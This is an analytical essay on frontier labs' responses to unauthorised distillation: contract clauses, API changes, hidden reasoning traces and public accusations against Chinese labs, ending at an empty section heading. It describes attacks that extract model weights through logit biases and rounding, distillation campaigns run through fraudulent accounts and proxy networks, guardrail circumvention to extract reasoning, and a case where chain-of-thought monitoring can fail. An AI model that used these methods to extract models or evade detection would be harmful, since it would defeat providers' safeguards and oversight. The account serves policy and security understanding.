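# How frontier AI labs have publicly responded to distillation of their models

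## What distillation is, and the contract terms that forbid it

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs, usually the larger and stronger one, is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), routinely distil their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. By early 2026 all three had publicly complained about outsiders distilling their models without permission. Their responses, which began with a line in the terms of service, had grown to include hiding their models' reasoning, making public accusations and closing accounts. It is harder to tell how much of their own case the companies believe, because a company that truly fears distillation and one that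 just wants to hinder its rivals could publish much the same blog post.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The student's developer starts with questions, many thousands of them, in whatever field the student is weak: programming tasks, mathematics, requests in a particular language. A script sends them to the teacher through its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives its answers, and saves every answer beside its question. The developer then trains the student on the pairs. The student reads a question and gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and training adjusts the student's internal numbers so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the saved answer, training pushes down the sum

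−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability. The teacher enters only through the text of its answers, so an ordinary paying customer has all the access that the method needs.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to a method that Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She told the senators that its common use today is to produce synthetic training data in bulk. Helen Toner heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, so she knows the industry's side but does not speak for it now.

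In a variant of the method, the teacher grades answers instead of writing them. The student writes several answers to each question, the teacher scores or ranks them, and training makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The student learns some of the teacher's judgement about what makes a good answer, though it receives almost none of the teacher's own prose. Toner lists AI-generated rankings and ratings among the datasets that frontier companies hold as trade secrets. Grading requests are probably also harder to spot, since many honest customers use one model to check another's work.

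Distilling a model is different from stealing it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and build on it. Toner estimates that a leading model's file is probably several terabytes. A thief who copied it would get the product of months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of training. A distiller gets only the model's answers, which can shorten or replace some stages of training a new model, but still needs a model to train, chips to train it on and people who know how. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American ones. Distillation also differs legally, because a distiller may have paid the list price for every answer, while copying the weights takes a break-in or a disloyal employee.

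### A dispute about permission

Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. It also sells distillation through Google Cloud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions these offerings in the same passage where it describes unauthorised distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. According to the report, distillation from Gemini "without permission" breaks Google's terms.

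OpenAI and Anthropic make similar exceptions to their restrictions on training. Under the "Permitted Exception" in the May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract for business customers, customers may use a model's outputs to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own service. They may also train models that sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute those models. Both allowances go back at least to OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have a general ban on training, but exempt customers of any fine-tuning service Anthropic offers, so long as the training serves only their use of that service. Customers who fine-tune a model through a lab's own service remain customers of that lab. A classifier built under OpenAI's exception belongs to the customer and need not earn OpenAI anything further, but the customer can't sell it to others because of the ban on distribution.

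Academics also distil commercial models. Toner reports that the field largely accepts this as long as nobody is building a competitor, but the contract terms are stricter.

### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI (2023) already barred customers in its March terms from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", months before the public disputes began to matter commercially. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect for individual users since 1 January 2026, retain those words and separately forbid automated extraction of output, which covers scripted collection through ChatGPT for any purpose. The business contract of May 2025 bars using output for AI models that compete with OpenAI's "products and services", subject to the exception above, and defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". A successor to that contract took effect on 1 January 2026,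 according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

Anthropic's ban is broader. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Training is only one example of what this forbids, so a rival that used Claude to write its software could be in breach without training anything on Claude's answers. The current *Usage Policy*, effective 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, prohibits using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, and does not limit this to competing models. The commercial terms incorporate the policy, so it binds business customers as well as individuals. Read literally, the policy covers a doctoral student who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand of Claude's replies.

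Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective that June, prohibited the same conduct but gave only "model scraping" as its example. The ban was therefore in place well before Anthropic publicly accused anyone. The current text adds "model distillation", which mostly updates the wording to the term now in common use.

Meta, by contrast, loosened its terms. It releases its Llama models as downloadable weights, and the Llama 2 licence of July 2023 barred users from using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, a year later, Meta dropped that bar and instead required anyone who distributes a model trained on those outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta was giving its weights away and wanted developers to build on them, so models that others trained on Llama's outputs were good advertising. Companies that charge for their models' outputs by the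 token don't have this incentive to allow distillation.

### What a lab can do about a breach

The quickest remedy for OpenAI and Anthropic is to cut off the user's access, which they can do without going to court. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access once it determines that a user has broken its terms. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its terms, and its usage policy also allows it to warn users or slow their service.

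Claims for money are slow, and the contracts limit what they can recover. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, though they can still ask a court to order the misuse stopped. Anthropic excludes lost profits from damages and, as far as the law allows, caps either side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A distiller who had spent $200,000 on Claude in that period would owe Anthropic at most $200,000, however much its student model earned. OpenAI's May 2025 contract allows lost profits to be recovered when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and its cap on total liability does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A large campaign run through false accounts could plausibly count as wilful misconduct, but OpenAI would have to find out who ran it.

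A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and no drafting can fully remove that limit. Hartford, a developer, argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that a user who owns a set of ChatGPT's answers may publish them under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restriction does not then bind whoever downloads them. His essay is not a legal authority, but its reasoning about third parties is standard. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. That might cover a customer who publishes answers, but not someone who finds them and never agreed to the terms.

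Copyright binds even people who never accepted a lab's terms, but the labs have given most of their copyright in outputs to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs, and both add the words "if any". That doubt is reasonable, because American copyright protects only what a human author has created. Anthropic makes its assignment conditional on the customer's compliance, so a distiller may never receive those rights, but that helps Anthropic only if the rights exist. Copyright also protects only the wording of a text, so anyone may learn the skill behind it. A lab that sued for infringement would have to argue that training on somebody else's text infringes copyright, after years of telling courts the opposite about its own training.

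Trade secret law is more promising, but nothing in this record shows that it has been tested. Toner says distillation "could potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets improperly, to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, but she describes the incidents the three companies have reported as contractual violations. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes of theft and warns of takedowns and legal action. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted the following day that it had announced no lawsuit. The cap in Anthropic's own contract and the companies' use of false accounts to hide their identities would be understandable reasons to hold back, so we can infer little from the lack of an immediate lawsuit about how much harm Anthropic thought it had suffered.

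Anthropic did act against an American rival, revoking OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025. OpenAI described its use of Claude as ordinary benchmarking and safety testing. Anthropic treated the use as a breach of its restrictions on competitors, but said it would continue to allow access for those two purposes. Distillation was barely an issue, because the clause covers any competing product and Anthropic did not have to show that OpenAI had trained a model on any of Claude's answers. Two months earlier, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic had cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was then reported to be buying. Both decisions cost Anthropic some revenue and inconvenienced its largest competitor, so it is hard to infer from either that Anthropic feared distillation.

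### The charge of double standards

Anthropic's February 2026 accusations drew a lot of mockery, including a Reddit user's "How the turn tables", which Lichtenberg quotes. Behind the joke is a serious complaint that the labs built their models from other people's work, mostly without asking, and now object when someone does the same to them. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. It also faced a separate case over scraping Reddit.

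The labs defend their own collection of data as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and do not claim that distillation is wrong in itself. Anthropic called it a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to the use of fraudulent accounts, the violation of its terms and the evasion of its regional limits. It also said such campaigns weaken US export controls on advanced chips.

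The distinction has some merit. An author whose book was in a training set had made no agreement with Anthropic, while a distiller opens an account and accepts the terms. But many websites' terms forbid scraping, so the labs are poorly placed to insist on their own. OpenAI's consumer terms are also lopsided. Users own the output but may not train a competing model on it, while OpenAI may use the same output to improve its services unless they opt out. The business contracts are fairer, since both OpenAI and Anthropic commit not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

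I accept most of the critics' argument, but I think it proves less than they suppose. A company can be inconsistent about whose work deserves protection and still sincerely believe that distillation hurts it.

### Actions that cost something

A reasonable way to judge whether a lab's response is sincere is by what the lab gives up to make it. An American lab gives up almost nothing by saying that distillation threatens national security, and the statement may bring tighter chip controls on its competitors. It gives up little more by adding a clause to its terms of service, so the presence of such a clause in every contract since 2023 is weak evidence of sincerity. A lab that turns away paying customers, or makes its product worse for honest ones, gives up something it would presumably rather keep, which is better evidence that it believes its own warnings.

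The lab has to lose more than it gains, though, and for the right reason. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, from September 2025, is a mixed case. It bars companies controlled by owners in places such as China, including any company more than half owned by firms based there, wherever it operates. Anthropic gave up customers by doing this and named distillation among its reasons. But it was also campaigning in Washington for stricter controls on China at the time, and a lab that asks the government to cut off Chinese firms looks better if it has stopped selling to them itself.

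## What labs stopped showing in 2024: token scores and o1's reasoning

In 2024 OpenAI and Google went beyond contract terms and began to withhold information that customers had been using. In March both restricted access to the scores their models give to possible next tokens, because researchers had shown that the scores exposed part of the models' weights. In September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid that reasoning from customers. Distillation had little to do with the March change but was probably one reason for the September decision.

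### How token scores expose a model's last layer

A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converting the scores into probabilities. Just before this step the model holds a list of numbers, a vector, that represents the text so far. The length of the vector is the model's width. To get the scores, the model multiplies the vector by one large matrix, which has a row for every token:

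z = W h

Here h is the vector, W the matrix and z the list of scores.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the width is 2,048. Every score list has 50,000 entries, but they are all computed from 2,048 numbers, so the lists can differ in only 2,048 independent ways. If an outsider collects score lists for many different prompts, the first 2,048 will each add something new, and every later one will be a weighted sum of those. The outsider can therefore find the width by counting the lists that add something new. Rounding errors make that count unclear in practice, so *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) measured how much the collected lists varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

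The same calculation recovers the matrix W itself, up to an unknown transformation. The company could change W and adjust the rest of the model to compensate without changing the scores, so an outsider can't tell from the scores alone which version it is running.

No commercial API returned complete score lists. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens, to encourage or suppress them. The attack combined the two features. It adds the same large bias B to four obscure tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token r that would have led anyway. If y stands for the reported log-probabilities, then for each obscure token i

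zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

and the attacker has its score relative to r. With 50,000 tokens this takes about 12,500 requests for each prompt, but every request is only a few tokens long.

OpenAI let the researchers try this on its models. They extracted the whole final matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo they measured only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the matrix would cost under $2,000 for one version of that model and about $8,000 for another.

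The final matrix is a small part of a model. In the largest version of GPT-3, which had a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, it held roughly 0.35% of the 175 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to recover the layers before it, because those are not simple multiplications. The attack is also not a form of distillation, since it recovers exact weights but none of the model's abilities.

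Token scores can help a distiller. If the student's developer has the teacher's probability q(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and not just the token the teacher wrote, training can reduce −Σ q(v) log p(v) at each position, where p(v) is the student's probability. The student then learns the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) mentions this as one possible reason most APIs don't return scores for the full vocabulary.

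### What OpenAI and Google changed

Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they warned the vulnerable companies in December 2023 and allowed the customary 90 days for a fix. Google then changed its API to limit requests that combined biases with reported probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic didn't need a fix because it had never let customers set biases.

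Developers learned of OpenAI's change when their code stopped working. In a thread on the company's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one of them found that a bias still affected which token the model wrote but no longer changed the probabilities the API returned. He had been using large biases to get the probabilities of particular tokens, as someone might to compare a model's confidence in answers A to E. He could no longer see those probabilities unless the tokens were already among the likeliest.

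The fix did not stop the leak completely, because an attacker who sees no probabilities can still search for the bias at which each token overtakes the most likely one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would cost about ten times as much as the original attack. They had also considered removing biases altogether, but noted that developers had legitimate uses for them, such as keeping a model's output to a required format.

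Fear of distillation seems an unlikely motive for any of this. A developer in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that OpenAI's API now returned the twenty most likely tokens instead of five. Twenty probabilities per token make better training data for a student model than five, so a company worried about distillation would probably not have offered more of them while it was closing a leak about its architecture.

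### The case for leaving the scores visible

Finlayson and colleagues found the same leak independently and thought companies might do better to leave it open. They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,096 for under $1,000. That figure was partly a guess, because their measurements pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They assumed the true width was the nearest power of two and that errors had inflated the measurements.

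They were more interested in what customers could do with the scores. The set of score lists that a model can produce is specific to that model and works as a signature. If a company's model starts giving different scores but the signature stays the same, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new signature suggests that it has retrained the whole model. This is useful to customers who build products on an API, since companies don't always announce such updates. An auditor could use the signature to catch a company that sells access to somebody else's open model in breach of its licence. The signature would not normally expose a distiller, because a student model trained on another model's answers has its own final matrix.

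They concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm, and that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. That seems right for the width, but the labs had little reason to weigh the benefits and harm the same way, because an audit mostly benefits customers and the lab bears any risk.

Later work found smaller leaks. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, showed that twenty log-probabilities from a single request reveal the number format of a model's scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. By then the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer returned token probabilities.

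The biases that customers add to token scores can leak information even when an API returns only the chosen token. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones because the spacing between the numbers they can store doubles at each power of two. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) chose biases that pushed scores across one of these boundaries, then used the winning token to work out the absolute size of the scores, which ordinary probabilities don't reveal. Under their assumptions about the arithmetic, recovering a pair of scores exactly takes at most 52 requests. They tested this on open models and common serving software, not on any lab's API. They propose subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias, which stopped the leak in their tests and let customers keep the feature.

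### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to write a long reasoning trace before its final answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a demanding American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. In the post's section "Hiding the Chains of Thought", OpenAI explains that customers would not see the original traces.

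Most of the explanation is about safety. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That works only if the model writes its reasoning freely. If OpenAI trained the traces to be polite and comply with its policies, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. But untrained traces may contain objectionable text, which OpenAI did not want to show users. In the post, OpenAI says it made the decision after weighing "multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage," and the option of monitoring, but it does not elaborate on the first two.

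ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model instead of the trace. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it had tried to make up for them in part by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. API customers got no reasoning at all. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out that OpenAI still billed them for the hidden tokens as output and suggested allowing for about 25,000 of these tokens on suitable prompts.

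Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely read notes on language models, was "not at all happy" that o1 hid its reasoning. When a complex prompt produces a wrong answer, a developer wants to see where the model misread it. He took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company wanted to stop others from training models on the reasoning it had paid to develop.

The worry makes sense because a student model can learn more from a reasoning trace than from a final answer. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, and training on the question and that number gives the student almost no help with the steps in between. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and it includes the model's wrong turns and the point at which it detected them. A student trained on the trace can learn by imitation some of what the teacher acquired through expensive reinforcement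 learning. A summary keeps the outline but drops most of the steps. Summaries and final answers are still of some use to a distiller, but OpenAI could not hide the answers because they are the product it sells.

OpenAI also discouraged users from asking o1 about its reasoning. Within days, some users reported emails that accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warned that further violations could cost them access to the model. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, which uses o1's code name, relays accounts that the phrase "reasoning trace", or even just "reasoning", was enough to trigger a warning. These users were guessing about an automated system, and OpenAI may have been looking for something more specific. Still, the emails make user experience an unlikely main reason for hiding the reasoning, since OpenAI would not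 need to threaten people who asked to read it if the concern were that most users would find it tedious.

### DeepSeek's open reasoning and the spread of summaries

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, showing its complete reasoning traces and making the weights free to download. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). Around that time, a user asked in a Reddit question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would show all of its models' thinking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a "much more helpful and detailed version" and gave "credit to r1 for updating us", as the headset maker VIVE quotes him on its blog. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, added that showing everything would make it easier for competitors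 to copy the model. In *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the obstacle "competitive distillation".

In February 2025, OpenAI began showing o3-mini's reasoning in more detail. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the earlier version as a high-level overview that gave developers little help in adjusting their prompts. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that the new version still did not show the raw trace.

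R1 weakened the case for hiding reasoning traces in two ways. Anyone who wanted traces to train on could now generate them with R1 for the cost of running it, so hiding o1's traces kept less from competitors. Traces from a stronger model would still be useful, though. R1 also let users see its reasoning. OpenAI had cited user experience as a reason to hide the reasoning, but within five months it was showing more of it because users liked what DeepSeek offered.

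Google and Anthropic nevertheless moved towards summaries that year. Google had already removed Gemini's raw reasoning from its API but left it visible in AI Studio, its developer website, because developers found it useful for debugging. In 2025 it replaced that too with summaries. Developers were furious in a thread titled *Massive Regression* on Google's developer forum. One called the summaries "entirely useless" and wrote that R1 was now worth more to him than Gemini. Google's staff conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed.

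Google gave product reasons for the change. According to VentureBeat, Logan Kilpatrick, who spoke for the AI Studio team, told users that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, and that the summaries were a first step towards giving developers access to reasoning through the API. He said Google could look into restoring the raw text in AI Studio. Google also introduced "thought signatures", which let a developer's software pass encrypted reasoning back to Gemini during a longer task, so that Gemini could keep using it but the customer could not read it. Simplifying the display doesn't require encryption, so Google evidently had some other reason to keep the text private. That reason could have been distillation, and in early 2026 Google did report attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning, but it could equally have been embarrassment over what the traces contained.

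Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full when it released the model in February 2025. With the Claude 4 models in May, it began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning traces. It said only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this, and it offered the raw text to customers who contacted its sales staff. If most traces still appeared in full, the measure would have been a poor defence against distillation, although the longest traces probably come from the hardest problems and may be the ones a distiller wants most.

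### What "competitive advantage" covers

OpenAI gave three reasons in one sentence and did not say how much each had counted. "Competitive advantage" is the least flattering, which makes it more believable, since a company that wanted only to look responsible could have cited only safety. But the phrase covers more than distillation. A rival's researchers could read a few dozen traces, see that o1 checked its work and tried other approaches, and try to train their own model to do the same without using any of OpenAI's text. OpenAI published several sample traces with the announcement, so it cannot have thought that a handful would give everything away. Publishing them fits a worry about bulk copying somewhat better than a worry about revealing the method.

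OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a summary of o1's reasoning but gave API customers nothing, which also suggests that it was concerned about distillation. Monitoring gave OpenAI a reason to hide the raw traces from everyone, but not to treat the two groups differently. A distiller would use the API to collect traces by the thousand. A more innocent explanation is that the o1 API was unfinished at launch and also lacked ordinary features such as streaming and image input.

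Weil's remark in early 2025 is more explicit than anything in the September post, but by then OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models and had an interest in talking about copying. The better evidence is that OpenAI kept withholding the raw traces despite complaints, even after R1 had made openness a selling point. OpenAI very likely did believe that competitors could gain from training on them. It is harder to tell how much it thought they would gain, because withholding the traces also protected its monitoring plans and spared it from having to answer for their contents.

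## Public accusations, from DeepSeek R1 to February 2026

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a more cautious official statement, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft also began investigating how DeepSeek had obtained its data.

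More detail came out through Congress in April. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got round its models' guardrails to extract reasoning, and American industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts. Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using its models to grade answers. The committee's report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The report drew on testimony from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in that finding.

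DeepSeek has denied part of this. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the company told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces DeepSeek's description of the data for R1's base model. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's synthetic data in the last stretch of pre-training (the long first stage, when a model learns from raw text).

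These denials are compatible with most of what OpenAI alleged. DeepSeek's staff could have extracted reasoning without training R1 on it, and neither statement covers grading. DeepSeek did not publish that data, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, from the American privacy group EPIC, warned at the time that everyone involved had reasons to present DeepSeek's advance as a breach of norms, whether or not it was one. OpenAI had a clear reason, since DeepSeek was giving away a model that rivalled one OpenAI charged for.

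### Identity checks and the ban on Chinese-owned customers

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify their identity before using its most advanced models through the API. They would need a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers broke its usage policies and that the checks would "mitigate unsafe use of AI" (Business Standard, 2025). OpenAI did not mention distillation, but the press made the connection. For example, Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* mentioned the DeepSeek investigation.

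The connection is plausible, because a distiller needs many accounts and the 90-day rule slows down creating them. But the rule would slow down a fraudster just as much. OpenAI was complaining to Congress about DeepSeek the same month, and a company that mainly wanted to publicise the threat would probably have given it as the reason for the checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the help page as of October 2026, adds business records and sometimes a selfie to the requirements, and still gives no reason for them. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have, so the check protects new models and features better than old ones.

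Anthropic was more open about its motives for banning majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, though distillation came late in its list of reasons. It first cited laws that can force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and the risk that their subsidiaries would use Claude to build military applications. An executive gave the *Financial Times* much the same explanation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions and described the ban as the first ownership-based one by a major American AI company.

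The ban was a costly and odd way to stop distillation. It works on subsidiaries that sign up under their own names, but a lab that buys access through false accounts has already broken the rules and loses nothing when Anthropic tightens them.

### Three disclosures in eleven days

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported unauthorised distillation in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House China committee on 12 February, Google released its threat report the same day, and Anthropic followed on 23 February.

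In its letter, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. It also said that networks of unauthorised resellers were helping people evade its controls, and that most of the activity it had seen came from China and some from Russia. Bloomberg's account includes no figures for the number of accounts or exchanges, and no specific request to Congress. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

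OpenAI's letter cited harms beyond lost sales. It warned that copied models often lose their safeguards in areas such as biology and chemistry, and complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. Censorship has little to do with distillation, but the complaint fits the letter's title, which Mahmood gives as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI had used similar language in March 2025, when it urged the White House to ensure that democratic AI prevailed over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI".

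Google Threat Intelligence Group, by contrast, named no lab or country, and attributed the attempts to distil Gemini to researchers and "private sector entities all over the world". Its one case study was a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which told Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language. Google inferred from the range of questions that the campaign was an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

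Google described harm to its intellectual property and said ordinary users were not usually at risk. It asked nothing of the government, but advised other companies that sell access to models to watch for the same patterns. It also mentioned defences that "can degrade student model performance", but did not explain how they work or say whether honest customers ever receive the degraded answers.

Elsewhere in the same report, Google did name several hacking groups based in China and described what each had done with Gemini. It may have been unable to trace the distillers, or they may really have been scattered around the world. Even so, by April others were attributing the attacks Google reported to Chinese companies. Yusuf Mahmood wrote in testimony to the House China committee that Google had accused Chinese companies, and Toner told the Senate that Chinese firms had carried out the attacks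 all three labs reported. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, says at one point that Google identified no particular actors and later that all three companies had traced campaigns to Chinese entities "with high confidence".

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed of the three. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude.

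| Lab | Exchanges | Share of total | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 20% | multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | coding and coordinating software tools |

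The total averages under 700 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could plausibly get through that many in a week, so a limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop legitimate customers. Some accounts were much busier than average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Limits on single accounts would therefore have caught a larger share of Moonshot's traffic than of the rest.

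Much of the traffic came through proxy services, which resell access to Claude through their own accounts. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which is harmless by itself. Anthropic says such prompts became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Detection therefore depends on comparing accounts, and Anthropic said it had built tools to do this. It said it had also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often exploited.

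Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with "high confidence". It matched the network addresses behind different accounts and examined metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also says that unnamed industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own systems.

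Outsiders can check almost none of this. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake", but it released no account records or network addresses, and its one sample prompt only approximates the real ones. Anthropic also can't see what a lab does with Claude's answers. There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek used them for training, because its prompts asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Few people would want that thousands of times except to train a model. The grading requests also match what OpenAI had told Congress about DeepSeek ten months earlier.

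The evidence on MiniMax is less specific, although MiniMax accounts for most of the exchanges. A company's own programmers would also want Claude for coding and tool use, and they would have had to get around Anthropic's restrictions even for ordinary work, because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies. Anthropic emphasizes that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but keen customers do that too. Still, thirteen million exchanges is a lot for in-house programming, and Anthropic says the prompts in all three campaigns were structured differently from those in normal use. Anthropic is probably right about MiniMax, but readers have to rely more on its word than they do for the other two campaigns.

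To show what the numbers meant for training, CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that 16 million exchanges come to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even divided among three labs, this would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. An equal split would give each lab roughly 8 to 21 times that amount, which is closer to one order of magnitude, and the actual split was far from equal. DeepSeek's 1% comes to between one and four billion tokens at the same number of tokens per exchange, which is less than the R1 set. The figures suggest that MiniMax collected an enormous amount of material, but they reveal little about DeepSeek, the company Washington was most worried about.

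### Whether safeguards survive distillation

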